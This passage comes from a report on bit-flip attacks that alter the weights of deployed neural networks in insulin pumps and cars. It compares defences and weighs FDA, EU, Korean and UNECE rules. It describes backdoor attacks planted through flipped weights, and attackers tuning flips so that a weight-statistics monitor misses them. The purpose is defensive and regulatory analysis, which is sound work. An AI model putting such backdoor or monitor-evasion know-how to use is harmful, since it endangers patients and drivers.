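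The fallback also determines how many false alarms a product can tolerate. Reloading a model before an insulin dose harms nobody, even several times a day, but a car that hands over control without warning creates a risk each time. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the product could set off the alarm, so the fallback has to be safe for long periods, not just a few seconds. In a safety argument, the manufacturer would need evidence for both the fallback and the detector.

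### Tests against new attacks

Many defences assume that attackers will choose bits in a particular way. RADAR, for example, protects the top bits of 8-bit weights because earlier attacks nearly always targeted those. Such a defence can do very well against the attack it was designed to stop and still fail against one that chooses bits differently.

Yan and colleagues compare four defences on ResNet-32 against two targeted attacks, and the results differ widely. TBT plants a backdoor, and TA-LBF makes the network misread one chosen image. Among the defences, BIN and RA-BNN store weights or intermediate results in a single bit, and Aegis lets the network stop at a randomly chosen layer and answer from there.

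| Result | BIN | RA-BNN | Aegis | ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT success | 94.8% | 74.5% | 19.9% | 8.1% |
| TA-LBF success | 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| Change in normal accuracy | −2.26% | −1.71% | −1.26% | +0.01% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair because the figures probably come from different experiments. TBT's success rate against BIN is higher than the 76.8% that Yan and colleagues report for an undefended ResNet-32. But TA-LBF succeeded every time against BIN and RA-BNN, even though single-bit weights make the older bit search much harder.

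ObfusBFA may also fail against CoarseHammer. Abumandour and colleagues argue that it would, because it relies on random flips being harmless, and a random flip in a bias often isn't. They did not test this, and the outcome is less certain than they suggest. CoarseHammer must use the network's structure to predict roughly where the biases will land in memory, and ObfusBFA changes that structure at random. An attacker who couldn't recover the new structure might miss the biases altogether.

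SANAI's main attack tests also target weights and omit CoarseHammer's approach. BARE-AI would probably detect a channel stuck at its maximum, but the published tests don't include that attack either.

A stronger test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and lets them try to evade it. BARE-AI's designers ran such a test using attacks built to keep the layer statistics normal, and the monitor missed up to 5.8% of them. An attacker could practise on a second-hand unit. If each new set of flips had an independent 5.8% chance of going unnoticed, 12 attempts would give the attacker about an even chance of finding one that the monitor misses. But BARE-AI sets its alarm threshold separately on each device, so flips that go unnoticed on the practice unit might still set off the alarm on the target.

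Some protections work without the designer having to guess which bits an attacker will choose. A hash of every parameter detects a changed bias as readily as a changed weight. Keeping different programs' data physically apart in memory stops one program from hammering another's. Abumandour and colleagues cite Citadel, a system that does this using 7.2% more memory on average, and expect it to stop CoarseHammer. Citadel would not stop faults injected with a laser, or an attacker who already controls the operating system.

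## How medical device regulators assess the risk

Manufacturers decide whether a device checks its weights, and regulators influence that decision through the evidence they require before the device goes on sale. None of the binding rules below mentions a network's weights, but most cover altered weights through general wording about security or unauthorised changes. Of the documents below, only a voluntary report from a standards body mentions model parameters.

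### Section 524B and the "cyber device"

The US Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It applies to companies that ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a "cyber device". The law defines this as a device that contains software the company validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technical features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA reads the internet condition broadly, so a Bluetooth link or a USB port can be enough. An insulin pump that exchanges data with a phone is therefore a cyber device, and so is nearly any hospital imaging server.

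The company has to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale. It also has to provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, and show that its processes give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, warns that the FDA can put a submission on hold if it lacks information the law requires.

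The bill of materials does not protect against weight tampering, because a pump with a flipped weight in memory contains the same components as before. The duty to keep the device secure does cover tampering, but the law leaves FDA to work out what that means for a neural network.

### FDA's cybersecurity guidance

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives FDA's current interpretation and replaced a version from June 2025. Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) explains that FDA reissued the guidance because it had just adopted a new quality-management rule and needed to update the references to it. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that the technical expectations stayed the same.

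The guidance is formally voluntary. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025), the notice that announced the previous version, states that a company may use another approach if it satisfies the law. But in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (2026), a study of three regulatory systems, Jung and Son argue that in practice a company needs to follow the guidance to get its device authorised. The guidance is also broader than section 524B. According to *An Overview of FDA's Guidance on Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, a post on a forum for regulatory specialists, it is not limited to devices with a network connection. This matters because laser and voltage attacks don't need one.

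FDA recommends that a manufacturer start with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can reach and wants. The manufacturer supports it with four kinds of diagram, called architecture views:

- The global system view shows the device and everything it connects to.
- The multi-patient harm view shows how one attack could hurt many people.
- The updateability view follows a software update from the manufacturer to the device.
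- Security use case views trace particular operations, such as a dose command, step by step.

A model weight altered in memory would show up in a use case view only if the manufacturer traced the dosing calculation as far as working memory. A diagram that stops at "device loads signed software" would leave it out.

The guidance then sets out eight groups of controls. The most relevant group covers the integrity of code, data and execution. Weights are data, so an unauthorised change to them is a failure of integrity. Secure boot checks the weights only at start-up, although it appears to cover this group fully. "Execution" implies checks while the device runs, but FDA's advice on execution is about program code.

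The recommended tests have a similar gap, because a manufacturer could do them all thoroughly without ever changing a stored weight. The tests include checks of each countermeasure, fuzz testing (feeding the device malformed inputs) and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.

The FDA wants manufacturers to rate security risks by exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness. For a random hardware fault, a manufacturer can estimate a failure rate from field data and use it to calculate the risk. Attacks have no such rate, and a single published tool could suddenly make them more likely. Rating exploitability avoids the need for a rate but relies on the rater's judgement.

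Regulators can continue to scrutinize a device after approval. Exponent (2026), a consultancy, reports that the FDA's manual for inspectors, in effect since 2 February 2026, has a section on cybersecurity.

### FDA's documents on AI

FDA's most specific text on AI threats, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It was on the second-priority list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 FDA moved it to the top-priority list for the following 12 months.

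The cybersecurity section of the FDA's draft guidance lists seven threats: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Inversion means working out private training data from a model, and evasion means crafting an input that makes the model produce a wrong output. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* describes these as risks that submissions for cyber devices should address.

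The FDA's list of seven threats does not include altered weights. Performance drift is the closest in effect, since the model gets worse after release. But Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* describes drift as an attacker changing the underlying data distribution, which leaves the model intact. Hunton's summary also mentions model bias caused by manipulated training data "or other exploits", which could cover a flipped weight if read broadly. The seven threats are only examples, as Blue Goat Cyber points out, so the omission does not excuse manufacturers from considering altered weights.

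FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes the manufacturer makes on purpose. The manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify the model, how it will test each modification and what the effects could be. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those modifications without a new submission for each one.

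Such a plan affects how a device can detect tampering, though it doesn't address tampering itself. Each retrained model has new weights and therefore a new hash. If an update replaces the model but not the reference hash, every pump that installs it will raise an alarm. If the pump accepts whatever hash arrives with the update, an attacker can supply one too. The plan should state how the manufacturer signs the new hash and what happens if an update fails halfway.

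AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515, 2025) comes closest to naming the problem. AAMI, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, writes standards for the device industry. Its report lists 15 types of threat. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, one of them is poisoning through "manipulation of training data or model parameters" to degrade performance or introduce backdoors. A one-bit backdoor attack such as OneFlip fits that description.

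The placement is awkward, though, because most engineers understand poisoning as something that happens during training. A team could respond to this threat by vetting its data and never check the device's memory. AAMI (2026) describes the report as covering threats during design, deployment, use and maintenance, which supports the wider reading of poisoning. FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards effective 19 February 2026, according to Arnett of the trade magazine *24x7*. Recognition lets a company cite the report in a submission but does not require it to.

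### What reviewers now ask

Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, has seen a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices. The questions surprise companies whose products have never needed cybersecurity documents, including those with a single USB port and no internet connection. The firm tells applicants to submit a risk management report, a threat model that covers AI, security use case views, the results of fuzz and penetration tests, and a description of the controls that prevent data leaks.

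Hogan Lovells's examples of reviewers' questions cover data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, but not changes to the model after release. The firm's list of mitigations that FDA recommends also focuses on data, and its example of an integrity check is a hash of the training data. This is weak evidence about reviewers in general, because a law firm sees only its own clients' correspondence and has an interest in making the process sound demanding. But it suggests that reviewers' questions follow the threats that FDA has written down.

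### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers cybersecurity in the safety requirements of Annex I, not in a separate chapter. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and specify the security measures it needs, such as protection against unauthorised access. They must also design programmable devices so that the risk from a single fault is removed or reduced as far as possible. A particle strike that flips one bit of a weight is a single fault, so on this point the European text is more useful than the American documents on AI. An attack that flips 13 chosen bits is not a single fault, so for that the manufacturer has to rely on the general security wording.

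MDCG 2019-16, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states' authorities, explains how to apply these requirements. It treats security as part of ordinary safety risk, defined as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition is hard to apply to weight tampering because the manufacturer has no probability to use. The manufacturer can use exploitability instead but should state this, or a low rating for ease of attack will look like a measured frequency.

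Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backups. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Changing the weights of a pump's AI model to alter its doses is such an attempt, whether or not the law mentions weights. The article lists attacks to guard against, including data poisoning, adversarial inputs and model poisoning. It defines model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, so the term does not cover changes to a model in a finished device.

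These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Under the Act as passed in 2024, a device's AI is high-risk if an independent assessor (a notified body) must check the device before sale. Automated insulin dosing falls in this group.

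It is uncertain whether Article 15 will still apply directly to medical devices in 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would apply to them only through the device rules. Unless lawmakers adopt such a change, manufacturers have to plan for Article 15 to apply from August 2028. Insulin systems take years to develop, so a company designing one now should meet Article 15 anyway.

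### A comparison of three systems

Jung and Son compared the rules of Korea, the United States and the EU by analysing two Korean, four American and four European official documents. They used the versions available on 7 March 2026 and recorded what each document covers, what evidence it requires before sale and what it requires afterwards. Both researchers read the documents independently and resolved disagreements through discussion. One of them prepares device submissions professionally, which helps with interpretation but may also have influenced it.

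Jung and Son found that all three regulatory systems aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and device functions. All three also assess security mainly through ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risks to patients. Jung and Son argue that this excludes threats with no obvious path to injury. That should matter little for an insulin controller, because a wrong weight can lead directly to a wrong dose. Threats to a triage tool are more likely to be missed, because its manufacturer can argue that a radiologist reads every scan anyway and rate a corrupted model as an inconvenience.

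The systems differ most after a device is on sale. Korea requires manufacturers to report electronic intrusions, which the law defines to include both hacking and high-power electromagnetic interference. No other provision discussed here mentions a physical method of this kind. The definition might cover an attacker who disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses, though lawmakers may have had larger weapons in mind. Korea's guideline for submissions also introduces the idea of "AI security" but lists no requirements for it, leaving applicants to add or select suitable ones.

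The United States and the EU have no reporting duty specific to cyberattacks on devices, so an attack enters the official record mainly when it harms a patient. Jung and Son probably overstate this limit. US manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, and the EU definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to harm. A corrupted dosing network that someone caught before it harmed a patient could qualify under either rule. The bigger obstacle to reporting is that the manufacturer has to know about the corruption, and a restart usually erases the evidence.

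Regulators can also act before anyone is hurt. In June 2019, the FDA and Medtronic warned that someone nearby could change the settings of certain MiniMed insulin pumps by radio, and recommended replacing older devices, although there were no confirmed injuries. A demonstration of weight tampering on a pump could presumably lead to the same response.

The study is based on documents, without interviews or incident data, so it can't show which problems reviewers catch. It mentions "model manipulation" as a risk of AI devices but doesn't examine altered weights separately.

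### How a submission could handle altered weights

Take a hypothetical insulin pump with an 11 kB dosing network. The pump stores the signed network in flash, copies it into working memory on the chip at start-up and computes a dose every five minutes. It receives settings from a phone over Bluetooth, so it is a cyber device. The threat model could contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
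| Asset | Weights, biases and step sizes in working memory |
| Threat | Someone changes them after the start-up check |
| Routes | A flaw in the Bluetooth software; a laser or voltage glitch on an opened pump |
| Effect | Wrong doses until the next restart |
| Worst harm | Severe low blood sugar, possibly death |

Next comes the rating. FDA does not prescribe a formula, but many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its version 3.1 calculates exploitability as

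8.22 × V × C × P × U

where V depends on how close the attacker has to be, C on how complex the attack is, P on the access rights it needs and U on whether a user has to do something. The highest possible score is 3.9.

For the Bluetooth flaw, V is 0.62 because the attacker has to be within radio range. C is 0.77, the value for low complexity, because every pump has the same weights at the same address and an attacker can prepare on a second-hand unit. If the flaw requires no password and no action by the patient, P and U are both 0.85, and the score is 2.8. The laser attack requires physical access (V = 0.2) and difficult preparation (C = 0.44), so with the same P and U it scores 0.5.

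The manufacturer should treat the Bluetooth route as a serious risk because the worst outcome is death. It might accept the laser route with a written justification, since the attacker would have to take the pump off the patient and open it. The reliability of the scores depends on the choices used to calculate them. A team that rated the Bluetooth attack as highly complex would get a score of 1.6 and might do nothing.

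A cosmic ray can cause the same bit error as an attack, and the manufacturer can estimate how often this happens. If the memory has an assumed error rate of 1,000 FIT per million bits, the network's roughly 90,000 bits have a combined rate of 90 FIT. A fleet of 100,000 pumps running continuously would then have about 79 bit flips a year. Most would be harmless, but the manufacturer needs to test which ones are not. The random fault belongs in the safety file with a probability, and the attack belongs in the security file with an exploitability score. Each entry should refer to the other, because one control can address both.

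The main control is a check before every dose, in which the pump hashes all the parameters and compares the result with a signed reference value. If they differ, the pump reloads the network from flash and logs the event. If the reload fails, it returns to a pre-programmed insulin rate and sounds an alarm. Two further controls cover what the hash misses. The chip's memory protection stops the Bluetooth software from writing to the weights or the checking program, and a dose cap that does not depend on the network limits the possible harm.

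To test the hash, engineers can flip each of the 90,000 bits in turn and confirm that the pump never doses from the changed network. At the normal rate of one dose every five minutes this would take 312 days, but with the cycle shortened to one second it takes 25 hours. A good hash will pass easily, so the harder tests matter more:

- Changing several parameters at once, including biases and step sizes, to confirm that the hash covers all of them.
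- Flipping a bit between the check and the calculation. If that gap lasts 30 milliseconds, only one random flip in 10,000 falls into it, but an attacker may be able to aim for it, so the dose limit has to hold on its own.
- Making the reload fail, and running a simulated patient on the fallback rate overnight.
- Hiring outside specialists to attack the Bluetooth software and try to write to the protected memory.

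*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis* (2025) presents tools for assessing the security of machine-learning medical devices before they go to a regulator.

### Whether weights need their own item

| Document | Status | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | US law | General wording on security |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, voluntary | General wording on code, data and execution integrity |
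| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft | Missing from the examples |
| FDA change-control guidance | Final, voluntary | Missing, since it covers the manufacturer's own changes |
| AAMI CR515 | Voluntary report | Parameters named, under poisoning |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | EU law | General wording on security and single faults |
| AI Act, Article 15 | EU law, from August 2028 for devices | General wording on attempts to alter outputs or performance |
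| Korean guideline and law | Guidance and law | General wording on system integrity and intrusion |

The general wording was enough for the worked example, since FDA's integrity item covers the threat and its existing groups supply the controls. Broad wording also remains useful as new attacks appear. A rule written in 2020 to protect "weights" would have missed the later attacks on biases and on compiled code, whereas "code, data and execution integrity" covers them all. Companies may also treat any list as complete and not consider threats beyond it.

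But the example worked because its threat model already had a row for altered weights. A team that hasn't read the research on bit flips would probably write "tampered software", answer it with secure boot, and pass a review by someone who hasn't read it either. They would not learn from the general wording that the copy of the weights in memory needs its own check. FDA has already decided that general wording is not enough for AI, since its draft lists seven threats. Because that list omits altered weights, it steers attention towards training data.

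It would be better to keep the general rule and add a one-sentence example to the draft, describing unauthorised changes to a deployed model's parameters, in storage or in memory, from any cause. This would place very little burden on manufacturers of small devices, but the manufacturer of a large imaging model might have to justify checking it once an hour instead of before every scan. FDA plans to finalise the draft by the end of September 2027, so there is still time to add the example.

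## How vehicle regulators and standards assess the risk

Carmakers assess accidental and deliberate faults under two separate standards, with different measures of risk and often in different departments, even when the faults affect the car in the same way. For example, a single flipped bit in the working memory that holds a lane-keeping network's weights could make the car pull to the right. The carmaker treats this as a matter of functional safety, which covers malfunctions, if a cosmic-ray particle flipped the bit, and as a matter of cybersecurity if somebody flipped it on purpose. Medical device makers assess both causes mainly under one standard for risks to patients.

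### Functional safety under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, is voluntary, but most large carmakers follow it. Engineers list the hazards a system could cause, such as steering out of the lane without a command, and rate each one on three scales. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for fatal ones. Exposure runs from E1 for rare driving situations to E4 for common ones. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

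The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Their sum gives the same result as the standard's table: 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

Leaving the lane at speed can kill people (S3) and could happen on almost any drive (E4), so the level depends on whether drivers can correct the error. A carmaker that limits steering commands, as openpilot does, might show that more than 90% of drivers correct it in time, which would lower the controllability rating to C2 and the level to C. A driverless car stays at level D because nobody is there to correct the error.

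| Level | Highest rate of dangerous hardware failures | Share of hardware failures that must be harmless or covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target |
| B | 100 FIT, recommended | 90%, recommended |
| C | 100 FIT | 97% |
| D | 10 FIT | 99% |

At 10 FIT, a million cars that each run 400 hours a year would have four dangerous failures annually.

A safety mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of a part's dangerous failures that the mechanism detects or corrects before they cause harm. ISO 26262 grades this coverage as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%).

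### A failure budget for the weights

The rate of dangerous failures that remain is

raw error rate × share of errors that matter × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

The 10 FIT allowed for level D must cover all the hardware that could cause the hazard, including the camera, processor, power supply and steering motor. Suppose the engineers allow 1 FIT for memory errors, and the model takes up 50 MB, or 400 million bits.

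If the weights are in DRAM, the server fault rates give a rough starting point. Four chips at 72 FIT each make 288 FIT for a 4 GB memory. The model fills one-eightieth of that memory, so its share is 3.6 FIT. In the openpilot simulations, 2.6% of random faults in the weights led to a hazard. No such percentage exists for the program code and other data in the rest of the DRAM, so a cautious engineer would count every error there as dangerous.

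Some accelerators keep the weights in on-chip memory (SRAM), which has far more particle-induced errors per bit. The table uses an assumed SRAM error rate of 1,000 FIT per million bits.

| | Weights in DRAM | Whole DRAM | Weights in on-chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate | 3.6 FIT | 288 FIT | 400,000 FIT |
| Share that matters | 2.6% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Dangerous errors without protection | 0.09 FIT | 288 FIT | 10,400 FIT |
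| Coverage needed to reach 1 FIT | None | 99.7% | 99.99% |

The on-chip weights need error-correcting code (ECC). Without it, a million cars would have about 4,200 dangerous errors a year. Even if the raw error rate were a hundred times lower, the weights alone would cause ten times as many dangerous errors as the whole car is allowed.

Without any protection, the weights in DRAM meet the failure-rate target for level D but not the other requirement, that at least 99% of failures be harmless or covered. If 2.6% of their failures are dangerous and nothing catches them, only 97.4% are harmless or covered. The requirement applies to the hardware as a whole, so better-protected parts could make up the difference, but ECC is the more obvious solution because the program code in the same memory needs it anyway.

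ECC alone may not be enough. In the server data, common ECC could not correct 17 of the 72 FIT per chip, or 68 FIT for four chips. To get down to 1 FIT, the car would have to detect and safely handle at least 98.5% of those errors. On-chip memory can reach higher coverage because designers place the bits of each word apart, so one particle rarely hits two of them.

These figures are only a starting point, because servers run in cooled rooms and the 2.6% comes from double bit flips in 32-bit floats on one simulated road.

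The random-failure budget is no use for judging an attack. At 3.6 FIT for 400 million bits, one particular bit would flip by chance only once in nearly 300 million years across a fleet of a million cars, so a safety engineer can reasonably ignore any single bit. But an attacker who knows which bit matters and has a way to change it can flip it deliberately. Diagnostic coverage is also misleading. ECC that handles 99.99% of random errors still misses some patterns of three or more wrong bits, and GPUThor produced such a pattern on a graphics card within days.

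### Rating an attack under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021 by ISO and the engineering society SAE, is the equivalent standard for cybersecurity. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment, usually shortened to TARA:

1. List what needs protection, such as the integrity of the weights.
2. Describe how an attacker could cause damage, for example by changing the weights so that the car leaves its lane.
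3. Rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe.
4. Work out the paths an attacker could take.
5. Rate how feasible each path is.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The standard permits several ways to rate how feasible an attack is. One, set out in an annex, assigns points for the effort an attack requires, with more points for a harder attack. The table uses this method to rate an attack in which someone breaks into the driving computer through its mobile connection and overwrites the weights. The row chosen in each category is an assumption.

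| | First attacker | After someone publishes a working tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | One proficient person: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 29 | 5 |
| Feasibility | Very low (25 or more) | High (13 or less) |
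| Risk value for a severe impact | 2 | 5 |

The risk value rises from 2 to 5 even though the car and the harm are the same. A carmaker might reasonably accept a risk of 2 at launch, but it would have to notice the new tool and reassess the risk.

A risk value only ranks risks, so a carmaker cannot convert a risk value of 2 into FIT, add it to the hardware failure rate and check the total against a target. The carmaker can therefore meet its target of 10 FIT and still have an unacceptable security risk.

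### UN Regulation 155

ISO/SAE 21434 matters in practice because of a law, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle cybersecurity rules. The EU, the UK, Japan and other countries apply these rules. The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know, but the requirements of the two correspond closely, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. The regulation has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024.

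A carmaker needs an approval authority to certify its cybersecurity management system and to approve each vehicle type. The certificate is valid for at most three years and covers how the company finds, rates and handles risks. For vehicle type approval, the carmaker must identify the critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The authority or its testing service then checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle.

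The assessment has to cover every threat listed in an annex, plus any other relevant risk. The annex doesn't mention neural networks, weights or bit flips, so the table matches the attacks described earlier to the closest entries.

| Attack on the model | Closest threat in the annex | Listed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Forged update with an altered model | Compromised update procedure | Secure update procedures |
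| Overwriting weights through a network flaw | Overwriting data or code through a communication channel | Access control |
| Rowhammer from an entertainment app | Corrupted third-party application | Security-assessed, authenticated and integrity-protected software |
| Voltage glitch or laser | Manipulation of electronic hardware | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access |

Another entry covers falsified "configuration parameters" of key functions, with brake data and airbag thresholds as examples. An assessor who reads this term broadly could include a network's weights.

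Some of the listed protections don't suit the attack. Access control, for example, doesn't stop Rowhammer. The regulation requires a different protection where the listed one is not sufficient, but the carmaker has to recognize when that is the case. An engineer who has never heard of Rowhammer would accept access control as sufficient.

A low rating also makes it less likely that anyone outside the company will test the protection. Authorities must focus their samples mainly, but not only, on risks that the carmaker assessed as high. They would probably not sample the weight attack with a risk value of 2, so a rating that is too low could go unchecked.

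The regulation is stricter after the sale. The carmaker has to monitor for new attacks until no vehicle of the type is left on the road, keep its risk assessment current, and report at least once a year that its protections still work. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the carmaker can then lose its vehicle approvals. A company that relied on ECC and used memory similar to the A6000's would have had to reconsider that reliance after GPUThor. Many cars are still on the road after their makers lose interest in them, so this duty is worth more against hardware threats that develop slowly than any test at launch.

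Carmakers must also log data that helps detect and investigate attacks. Safety and security engineers need to work together on this because a memory controller reports errors without identifying their cause. At 288 FIT, a car would have a random memory fault about once in 3.5 million hours. If one car logs errors in several unrelated parts of its memory within an hour, the cause is probably a defective chip or an attack. A safety team that files each corrected error as harmless could miss either problem.

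According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. Suppliers of perception networks or driving chips have duties only through their contracts with the carmaker. An add-on that the owner fits later, such as comma's openpilot device, has no Regulation 155 approval of its own.

### UN Regulation 156 and software updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the companion to Regulation 155, covers software updates. The software company itemis explains that it also has two levels. The authority checks the carmaker's update system, including how it protects the integrity and authenticity of update packages, and then checks each vehicle type. For every update, the carmaker must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, and whether it changes anything the authority approved, and must confirm that the update passed its tests.

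A retrained model delivered by update goes through this process because its new weights may change how the car steers. The process protects well against a forged model file but does little against changes made after installation.

Approved software has an identification number, the RXSWIN, which the carmaker must protect against manipulation. The number identifies the software version but isn't computed from the software's contents. If a bit flipped in one of the AI model's weights, the car would still report the correct number, so an inspector reading it through the diagnostic port wouldn't detect the change.

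The regulation also uses the term "integrity validation data", which includes checksums and hash values, according to Glama's copy of *UN Regulation No. 156*. Carmakers therefore already keep the reference values they would need to check a model, but the regulation does not require the car to compare them with the weights in working memory during a drive.

### Standards for AI in vehicles

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Its scope includes trained models, and it lists three sources of danger: "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors".

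In a lane-keeping network, an output insufficiency could be a failure to detect a faded lane marking even though every weight is exactly as trained. A systematic error could be a bug in the conversion to 8-bit integers that puts the same wrong step size into every car. A random hardware error could be a particle strike on one weight.

ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as tailoring or extending two existing standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. Deliberate tampering fits neither category. The scope, table of contents and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention cybersecurity, and the introduction's list of related publications leaves out ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. A carmaker that used only ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 would have no step for considering an attacker.

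The omission is defensible because ISO/SAE 21434 already covers attacks on any electronic system in a car. But that standard doesn't address neural networks specifically, so the experts who know which weights matter most work under ISO/PAS 8800, a different document from the one used by the experts who consider attackers. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, which would be a good time to add a cross-reference to ISO/SAE 21434.

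ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns cases where a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, such as when a camera faces a low sun. It excludes hardware faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and attacks, which cybersecurity standards cover.

Engineers could easily mistake a backdoor for a SOTIF problem. If an attacker used a OneFlip-style change to make a network misread signs that carry a certain pattern, engineers would see it work on ordinary signs and fail on a few odd ones. They might collect more pictures, retrain the network and release an update. The update would remove the backdoor by accident, and nobody would look for the attacker. Comparing the car's weights with the approved copy before retraining would show whether they had been changed.

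UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman, the software safety researcher who testified in the Toyota case, led the drafting. The manufacturer must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics the argument must address, but it sets no failure-rate target and requires no particular test. The topics include security where it affects safety, although UL 4600 leaves the methods to other standards. This makes it the most natural standard for addressing both causes of a wrong weight together, but it offers little help in judging how likely an attack is.

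### Approval before sale and recall afterwards

In Europe and other places that use the UN rules, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the carmaker sells it, a system known as type approval. Countries that have signed up to the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals. In the EU, UN regulations apply in type approval either as requirements or as alternatives to EU law, according to a legislative proposal by the European Commission (2025).

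The United States has no such approval. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) steps in if a vehicle turns out not to comply or to have a safety defect. The federal standards have no counterpart to Regulation 155, and the cybersecurity advice NHTSA published in 2022 is voluntary.

The threat of a recall still gives American carmakers a reason to take attacks seriously. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a motorway, although no attacker was known to have used the flaw. A convincing demonstration of weight tampering on a production car could also lead to a recall.

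| | Type approval under UN rules | Self-certification in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the security before sale | Approval authority or its testing service | The carmaker |
| Risk assessment for altered weights | Required through general wording | Voluntary |
| Regular reports on attacks | At least once a year | No general duty |
| Main sanction | Refusal or withdrawal of approval | Recall and fines |

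The European system is more likely than the American one to catch a missing protection before anyone drives the car. Its weakness is that the authority relies mostly on the carmaker's own list of risks. The American system reacts to evidence of a defect, and a wrong weight in working memory rarely leaves any.

One American rule that does cover software before sale is a January 2025 Commerce Department regulation, which bans automated-driving software with certain links to China or Russia starting with model year 2027. It could keep out a supplier who might hide a backdoor in a model, but it doesn't address changes to the weights of an approved supplier's model.

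### Rules for automated driving in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. The forum also amended around ninety regulations, some of which assume a car has a driver's controls, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

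The rules come in two versions with nearly the same technical content because the countries involved belong to different treaties. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains the difference. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's decisions. The Global Technical Regulation is for countries that will write the requirements into their own law, whether they use type approval or self-certification.

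Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails only if more than one-fifth of the countries object. Connected Automated Driving had expected it to take effect within about a month of adoption.

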